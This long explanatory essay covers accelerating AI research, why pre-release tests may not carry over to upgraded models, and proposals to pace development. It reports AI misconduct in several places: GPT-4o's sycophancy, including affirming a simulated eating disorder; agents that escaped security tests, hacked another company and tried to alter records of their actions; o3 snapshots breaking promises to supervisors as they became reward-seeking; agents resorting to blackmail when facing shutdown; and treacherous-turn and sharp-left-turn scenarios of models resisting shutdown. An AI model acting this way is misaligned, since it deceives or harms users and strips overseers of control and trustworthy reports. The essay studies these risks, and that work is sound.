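In a trial that METR published in 2025, programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか*, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

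In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR reported new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up rather than slow them down, but it no longer considered this kind of randomised trial reliable. Such trials need programmers who are willing to do some of their work without AI. If those who benefit most refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks on which AI would help most, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

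Surveys are still affected by the gap between what people believe and what measurements show. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its criticisms included the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

People may also mean different things by "four times as productive", which is how Anthropic's staff described themselves earlier in 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, under which Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The article describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview,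 *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

In a more concrete question, OpenAI asked 101 research employees what their team would give up for three months to keep its coding agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff would do as well as the full team without agents, then the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far less than twelve times. These answers are still opinions, and teams that have reorganised their work around agents would do worse without them than teams that never had them.

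### One doubling or many

AI can double the speed of a company's research without starting an intelligence explosion. Suppose two companies each used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and AI raises this to 30. The first company stays at 30 points a year. The second doubles its pace again each time it gains another 30 points, so the first 30 take twelve months, the next 30 take six and the 30 after that take three.

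After one year, both companies have gained 30 points. After 21 months, the first has gained about 53 and the second 90. On a graph, the first company's line bends upwards once and then stays straight, while the second's keeps getting steeper. METR had about a year of data after the change, too little to tell these two patterns apart. With only a few new models each year and an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, even a second rise could take months to recognise.

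A second bend would not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because Anthropic is also adding staff and compute. If the company stopped adding them, AI's help would have to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, that help would have to grow by roughly 15% for each point on Epoch's index.

Evidence from inside the companies could show a change sooner than the index does. If agents started finishing the tasks at the bottom of OpenAI's table and supplying more of the central ideas, people would slow the research less. A company could also test the effect directly by giving different generations of AI to similar teams with equal staff and compute, then comparing the improvements each team found.

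Christiano's old forecast implies a particularly sharp rise, with the second doubling of speed taking about six months. His forecast was for the whole field, but if Anthropic began that second doubling in October 2026, it would reach four times its old pace by about April 2027.

### How forecasters reacted

METR's estimate changed some prominent forecasts. In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had written that its timelines had shortened only slightly. Five days after METR's report, it published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), stating in the subtitle that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all.

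The forecasters behind the update all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

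Todd had been cautious earlier in the year, when the apparent acceleration was based largely on one model and might have come from extra compute. After METR's report, he extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would start leading the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he made only minor changes to his forecast after the report because he already expected roughly this result. He thinks people who revised their forecasts dramatically were right to do so, but that their earlier forecasts were wrong. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz is not reassured, and thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

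The new forecasts depend heavily on an estimate for one company, Anthropic, over one year, and on how its pace of progress changes afterwards. If Anthropic keeps its doubled pace until the end of 2027, it will make as much progress as it would have made in a little over two years at the old rate. Unless that is enough to produce systems that can replace the best researchers, the pace will have to rise again for the AI Futures Project's forecast to come true.

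## Why tests and safeguards may not carry over to the upgraded system

If AI research speeds up again, each release will differ more from the last, and safety tests of one model will be a poorer guide to the next. Developers test every new model before release, but testers can only look for problems they have thought of, in situations they can create. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT in several ways, released it to everyone, and withdrew it within a week.

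### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company explained what had gone wrong in a second, longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had trained the model further by reinforcement learning, scoring its answers with several reward signals. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

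The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and severe harms. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched it.

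The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had used almost the same measure to train the model and to check it. Training rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial then measured whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to win approval in the wrong way was bound to do well.

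OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems, even when metrics are good. These changes should catch the same fault next time, but nobody can write a test for a fault they haven't thought of.

### Why a stronger system might be harder to withdraw

The rollback worked because the fault was visible in ordinary conversations, millions of people could report it, the model did nothing to prevent its removal, and OpenAI still had an older version that worked. A far more capable assistant might be harder to replace.

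Suppose the assistant with forty million users takes twenty actions a day for each of them, such as sending a message, changing a file or paying a bill. If the developer needs three days to notice a fault in the new model, it will have taken 2.4 billion actions by then. Restoring the old model doesn't reverse the payments or recall the messages.

The new model would also have all the old one's permissions from the start. When a user lets the assistant read a company's source code, that permission goes to an account, which stays the same when the developer replaces the model. The old model may only have been able to use the code to fix simple bugs, whereas a much stronger one could find weaknesses that would let it take over the company's servers. The user was partly relying on the old model's lack of skill when granting access, but the permission settings don't reflect that.

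A developer could cancel every permission at each upgrade and ask users to grant them again. But forty million people would then see requests they had already approved, and most would probably approve them again without reading them.

Replacing every copy at once also removes the variety that limits mistakes among human workers. Accountants catch some of each other's errors because they have different weaknesses, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A fault too rare to show up in testing can also occur many times a day after release. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If forty million users each have one conversation a day, it will happen about forty times on the first day.

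As *The Problem* points out, developers can quickly redesign and update even AI systems already in use. They can also make repairs quickly, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's instructions. But organizations and other software may already depend on the new model. A hospital might have connected its appointment system to an ability that the old model lacks, or a firm might have stopped employing the people who did the work. Even in 2025, OpenAI restored the old version gradually to avoid causing new problems. The more useful an upgrade is, the harder it is to reverse, so a developer with weak evidence of a fault may decide to wait.

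Users had little say in these updates. After the GPT-4o rollback, a user quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked for a list of changes before each update and a way to postpone or refuse it. Both measures would help people who can judge the risk, and some of them would still be on the old model if the new one failed.

The system itself might also interfere with a rollback. Chan and colleagues describe a recent incident in which many of a company's AI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, found a way to coordinate. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into another company's systems and tried to alter the records of their actions. The company could still shut these agents down, but Chan and colleagues warn that copies of more capable systems might keep running on machines outside their developer's control, and restoring an old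 version would not remove those copies.

### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

A system could pass every test and still become dangerous later if it behaved well only because it was weak. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this change a treacherous turn. At low ability, smarter systems are usually safer because they make fewer mistakes, so people learn to trust each improvement. Bostrom argues that past a certain point, further improvement makes a system more dangerous, and that people could not foresee this from the earlier record of growing safety.

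In the best-known version of this concern, a system has aims that its developers wouldn't accept, and it cooperates until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom suggests that it might even accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar aims. It might also fail on purpose, in an interesting way that led them to trust their next design too much.

A treacherous turn can also happen without any earlier deception. Bostrom imagines a system whose aim is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and it gets better at both. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its aim has not changed, but its behaviour matched the sponsor's wishes only while its options were limited.

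Critics reply that today's language models are already fairly general and mostly do what people want, with no sign of a secret plan to gain power and act against people later. This is a good reason to doubt that current assistants have such a plan. It is less reassuring about a model that has no long-term plan but does whatever it predicts will score well, because its good behaviour could also disappear when its circumstances change.

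### How further training can change a model's motives

Many upgrades consist of more reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work. The model may learn to do the task its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

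Graders normally reward what developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one usually behave the same way. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues had to make a model believe that the grader and the developer wanted different things. Telling the model this might not work, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. They therefore trained models on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks that treated the claim as fact.

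Researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. According to the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy then used the first style 80% of the time and the second copy used it 30% of the time, the gap of 50 percentage points would measure how much more the model followed the grader than the leadership. Because both sets of documents discuss both styles, greater familiarity with one style can't alone explain the gap.

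Højmark and colleagues applied this method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later snapshots tended to follow the grader more. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to authority in general.

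They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, although it can't finish the job without it. This is how often each snapshot broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

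With further training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. A tester who saw only the column for honesty would miss this and conclude that the model had become more honest, since it broke its promise 9% of the time instead of 24%. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it recognised that the testers were grading honesty, and then lie in ordinary use. Retraining might not help, because the model might learn only that graders punish lying in that particular situation.

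To check the method, the researchers trained one model to favour the user, another to favour the grader and a third to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports that a model trained to cheat on its tests averaged a gap of 86 points on one measure, against 33 for the same model without that training.

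The o3 results don't show how the released model behaved, because OpenAI trains its models for safety before release. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reward-seeking therefore seems to be a possible but not inevitable result of this training.

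Researchers are starting to study why such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trait that had no effect on reward became more common because it tended to occur alongside behaviour that increased reward. For example, suppose a model gives 50 confident answers and 50 cautious ones, and 40 of the confident answers and 30 of the cautious ones are correct. If training strengthens every correct answer, 57% of the answers it strengthens are confident, even though tone isn't graded. The simulation also showed that a trait can't spread this way if the model never displays it.

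Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards. Unlike a trick for one kind of puzzle, this earns rewards on every task. In the simplified model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. If this holds for real models, the broad training that a general-purpose assistant needs could make it more reward-seeking.

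Bad habits learned in training may stay within limits, however. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded work, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. Most users never mention a grader, so ordinary use might be safe. But someone who learned to present a harmful request as a graded task could exploit the weakness.

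### The sharp left turn

An upgrade that leaves a model's motives unchanged could still cause trouble if those motives worked only in the situations the old model could handle. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that some AI system will eventually become able to master fields far beyond its training, such as bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not extend to them. He calls this transition the "sharp left turn".

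Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to follow instructions in plain English, to let operators remove them from a game and to avoid stripping the landscape of resources. They also give the right answers to moral questions, so the company concludes that it has been lucky and the problem was easy. Then one system becomes far more capable and works out that it can achieve almost any aim better if nobody switches it off. It stops accepting shutdown, because training had given it only a habit of doing so, which it had never before had a reason to question.

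Soares thinks abilities carry over to new fields better than good aims do. People can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many tasks, and getting those lessons wrong leads to failures that prompt correction. For example, an engineer with false beliefs about steel will build bridges that fall down, but one who builds excellent bridges for a bad purpose gets no comparable correction.

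His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire because these usually led to more descendants. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires rather than making reproduction their goal, and they invented contraception.

Good test results before the turn would not reassure Soares, because he expects weaker systems to keep improving on such tests anyway. He admits this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late. He says a real understanding of how intelligence works could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without such a turn, though he can't say in advance which levels.

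Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans advanced suddenly because culture let them build on what earlier generations had learned, and that AI developers have no similar gain left to unlock. He estimates that a human brain makes more than a billion small learning steps in twenty years, so even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Evolution had made almost no use of what people learned during their lives, whereas AI developers already use most of their compute for the learning itself.

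Pope accepts that AI systems could cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research, but he thinks developers could run experiments along the way. He also expects most safety methods to keep working after an upgrade. He lists eight methods and eleven recent capability advances, and he doesn't expect any of the 88 pairs to conflict badly. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit (2023) considers part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, but Pope's list doesn't depend on that account.

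Pope's list is good evidence about ordinary upgrades. Many of the advances on it made training cheaper or more stable without changing what the models were learning to do. Developers later moved to large-scale reinforcement learning, which was a bigger change, and the o3 experiments suggest that it can alter a model's motives as well as its abilities.

Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a new learning method, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. But in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he thinks the danger is real for a different reason. People have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, yet they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons by coming up with ideas, keeping those that made sense and building on them. They also created options, such as ice cream and video games, that didn't exist when their drives evolved. An AI system that could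 learn in this open-ended way would also keep creating new situations for itself.

If Byrnes is right, tests before release can't give developers much confidence in a system that keeps learning. He compares this testing to predicting how someone's values will change over decades. Developers would have to keep supervising the system while it was in use, which Byrnes considers much more promising than testing, provided that people can follow what the system is doing.

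Byrnes attributes the optimistic reply mainly to Beren Millidge and Pope. They argue that people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, someone who has no idea how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one. If an AI system learns such preferences, they could guide it even after it gains the ability to act against them. Byrnes answers that this works only if the system's desire to respect those preferences is strong enough to survive everything it later learns.

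Experiments show that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations used in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a model improved on 44 of 53 tests after OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating in unrelated tasks. The model also became harder to corrupt with later harmful training.

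Explaining the reasons for a value may help too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports a study in which one model read documents about why its intended values mattered before seeing examples of the right behaviour. In tests where an AI agent faced shutdown and could respond with blackmail or spying, its rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7%. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the effect survives heavy reinforcement learning.

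These results count against the idea that trained values are always shallow. But they come from models of roughly constant ability, so they don't show what happens when ability rises sharply. A reward-seeking model could also improve on many of the same tests just by getting better at recognising what they measure.

### Work that people can't check

Developers can correct bad behaviour only if someone recognises it. OpenAI's users could tell within a few days that a chatbot was flattering them. They might not recognise a subtle flaw in a new drug or in a financial plan that takes twenty years to fail. If people reward answers that look right, training favours a model that gives convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

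Even when people understand the work AI systems produce, there can be too much of it to review carefully. If a company's AI agents write eight times as much code as its staff used to, and the same number of people review it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI research, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. They also cite evidence that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. If a system with harmful aims helped to build its successor, it might pass those aims on.

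People can often check work that they couldn't have done themselves. A computer can verify a long mathematical proof, and a patient can tell whether a treatment relieved their pain without knowing how it works. AI systems can help people check the rest. For example, one could read all of the new code and point out the ten lines that most need human attention. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem, but that reliable oversight by AI remains unsolved.

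Byrnes sees a circular problem in relying on AI to do most of the safety research. He thinks AI tools might make human researchers about 50% more productive. A tenfold gain, or replacing the researchers, would require systems that could develop new ideas on their own and judge them well, and he considers such systems dangerous. The developer would therefore need to solve the safety problem before it could safely use the systems meant to solve it. His argument is strongest if the ability to develop and judge ideas arrives all at once. If it develops in stages, the systems at each stage could help somewhat in making the next ones safe.

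### Learning from the versions in between

A sudden jump would leave developers with no intermediate system to learn from. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can imitate Martian conditions on Earth, but the craft first meets the real atmosphere when it arrives, and a mistake then can destroy it. Testing a superintelligence in a simulated company poses a similar problem, because the system can't do real harm there and may realise that.

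The problem is much smaller if the developer reaches superintelligence through twenty modest upgrades, because it can repeat its tests after each one and repair any weakened safeguards before going further. A commenter on Byrnes's article argues that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Byrnes replies that success so far is not evidence about a transition that hasn't begun. He does expect that transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, but he fears that people will waste the time.

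Developers can also release each version in stages. If the assistant's developer gives a new model to 1% of its users for two weeks, and each has one conversation a day, the trial covers 5.6 million conversations. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would probably appear five or six times, while 99% of users were still on the old model. But someone has to recognise the fault. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o failed because the company was measuring approval. A system that knew it was on trial could also behave well until the trial ended.

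Upgrading in small steps also makes it easier to use AI for oversight. The twelfth version has nearly the same abilities as the thirteenth, so it has a reasonable chance of understanding the newer model's work and noticing any deception. It would have a much poorer chance with the twentieth. But neighbouring versions might share blind spots, so people would still need independent tests.

Even a gradual rise in capability is unsafe if small risks add up. If each of twenty upgrades has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault is about 33%. A developer with enough time might still find it before the system became too powerful to correct. But if thorough testing takes six weeks and the company finishes a better model every two weeks, testing them one at a time would fall behind. The company could release only every third model, which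 would make each step larger, or release models it had only partly tested.

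## How little time there might be to respond, and what has been proposed

Governments, rival companies and the public would also need time to respond to a rapidly improving AI system, and they would probably start later than its developer, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Suppose AI research has become ten times as fast, and the assistant's developer keeps a new model to itself for eight weeks. In that time, the developer makes as much progress as it would in about a year and a half at today's pace, while forty million people go on using the old version. By the time they get the new model, the developer already has much better ones.

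Chan and colleagues sort the dangers of an intelligence explosion into three groups. AI's capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight and control of the systems, and the checks that keep any one group from becoming too powerful could fail. All three dangers are worse when there is less time to respond.

### What outsiders can see

In March 2026, AI systems completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. By August, that share had risen to 26%. The increase required no change to Anthropic's products, and outsiders know about it only because the company published the figures.

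Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules, including laws in California and New York, either don't properly cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify which figures companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these have gaps and differ between companies, so a regulator could easily miss the start of an acceleration.

Holding a model back from the public can widen this gap. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic is delaying the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. The delay keeps the models away from criminals, but Anthropic's researchers can still use them to build the next ones, and fewer outsiders can test them.

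### Five weeks, a law and a vaccine

Chan and colleagues forecast that once AI had been doing all the research for a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal, in April 2021, to coming into force, in August 2024. At ten times today's pace, AI would make progress in that time that would now take about 33 years, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

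Developing a vaccine can take less time than passing a law. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began giving people a fully tested vaccine that December. Those eleven months were a record, but they would correspond to about nine years of AI progress. It then took most of another year for half the world's people to get a first dose.

Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. The US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. But even two weeks would correspond to about five months of AI progress, and paying out money is easier than deciding which AI research to allow. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or unenforceable, though it could also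 make politicians pay attention and speed up reform.

Comparing the speed of attack and defence matters most where defence depends on physical work. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, transport and inject each vaccine dose. In computer security, AI could speed up attack and defence about equally, so defenders might keep pace, although someone at a hospital or water company still has to approve and install each software fix.

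Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. A company's deliberations and society's attempts to understand a new system would probably not become ten times as fast. Safety research may also lag because its progress is harder to measure.

Chan and colleagues admit that all this is uncertain. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. AI could also accelerate safety research and help governments respond.

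### When a lead of months becomes decisive

If one of two equally advanced companies automates its research and begins to work ten times as fast, after a month it will have made ten months of progress at the old pace. Its rival will have made one month of progress, leaving it nine months behind. After four months the gap will be three years, unless the rival has copied the leader's methods or automated its own research.

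Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. Rivals who feared this might threaten or launch an attack before the leader got too far ahead. A government could also depend less on its own people. Officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but someone who had automated their work would need fewer of them to agree.

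A three-year lead in software does not give a country a three-year lead in ships or missiles, because factories still have to build them. The danger is therefore greatest where the weapon is itself software. A lead would also matter less if other countries soon got similar systems or if AI helped defenders more than attackers, and Chan and colleagues consider both possible.

No company wants to stop for even two months if it could fall years behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two companies might be better off if both slowed down, but each gains by racing, whatever the other does. If only one slows down, it loses its position, and the dangerous system may arrive almost as soon.

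In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies described this pressure in an open letter, reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. They said the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace automated AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

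### What companies have done

That summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their security tests and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He also said that AI companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

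Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He worried that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that they then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

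Amodei wants more time now because current models can deceive, cheat and hack, which gives researchers something to learn from. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to show the faults that matter, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company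 has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than a hundred others.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said the wait could lengthen over time.

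People outside the company can do little to check either measure. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed in October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but Anthropic alone decides when to end it. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety and security work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. This can be hard to judge, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for research.

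Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the earlier, temporary changes of pace Anthropic had announced were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns at every leading company that outsiders could verify. To him, serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### Why six weeks might delay the danger by only days

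The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's measures into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he and his colleagues think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figures differ so much because Anthropic is delaying one training run but not its research. Its staff and existing models will keep working on better algorithms in the meantime, and when the run starts in January, they can use whatever they have found. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, six weeks of research will let the same chips do about 13% more.

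Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given during those six weeks. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than it is with existing models. The company then loses 6% of six weeks' work, or about two and a half days. If the speedup were 50%, it would lose three weeks. The delay therefore gains more time when the next model is a large step forward.

The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop itself. If Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, the model predicts that AI able to do all AI research would arrive a median of about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because people and older models keep working during each one.

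Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

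Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. Even if the waits added up, six would total only twelve weeks.

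Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair way to judge how far Anthropic could fall behind its competitors by delaying, but it doesn't measure how much time society gains. The delay could still be worthwhile because of what Anthropic does with it. For example, if the company used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, that would help even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days.

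### Proposals for governments

Chan and colleagues want governments to get more information about automated AI research, develop ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They argue that governments must prepare in advance because progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking.

One proposal is for companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would help researchers estimate how strong the feedback loop is. Governments could require independent tests before a company used a new model internally, or place inspectors inside the company, as the United States does at nuclear power plants.

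Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. He wants the law to require such access at every leading company, and a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a dangerous one even if the company planned to use it only for its own research. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI by making tests compulsory, including tests for automated research.

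There are many ways to slow the feedback loop directly. Ord lists several possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, which could be laws, industry standards or company policies:

- careful monitoring
- keeping meaningful human control
- limits on how much capability can increase per month
- compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability
- bans on some approaches

A monthly limit would be hard to enforce with current measurements. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could only narrow its estimate of the company's speed-up to between 1.5 and 2.8 times. A waiting period is easier to check, because an inspector needs only the date training ended and a record of how the company used the model.

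Amodei would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but he proposes no specific thresholds. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Counting chips is probably easier than judging whether safety has kept up, especially since Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the present science of risk assessment. But as algorithms improved, companies would get more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap would slow research less over time.

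Chan and colleagues add that companies could run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, and that data centres could prepare to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. They also warn that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

Any agreement between countries would need a way to detect cheating. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic suggested in June that arms-control treaties on nuclear missiles could serve as a loose model. AI research may be harder to inspect than missiles, which are large and countable, because a data centre serving customers looks much the same from outside as one running a million AI researchers.

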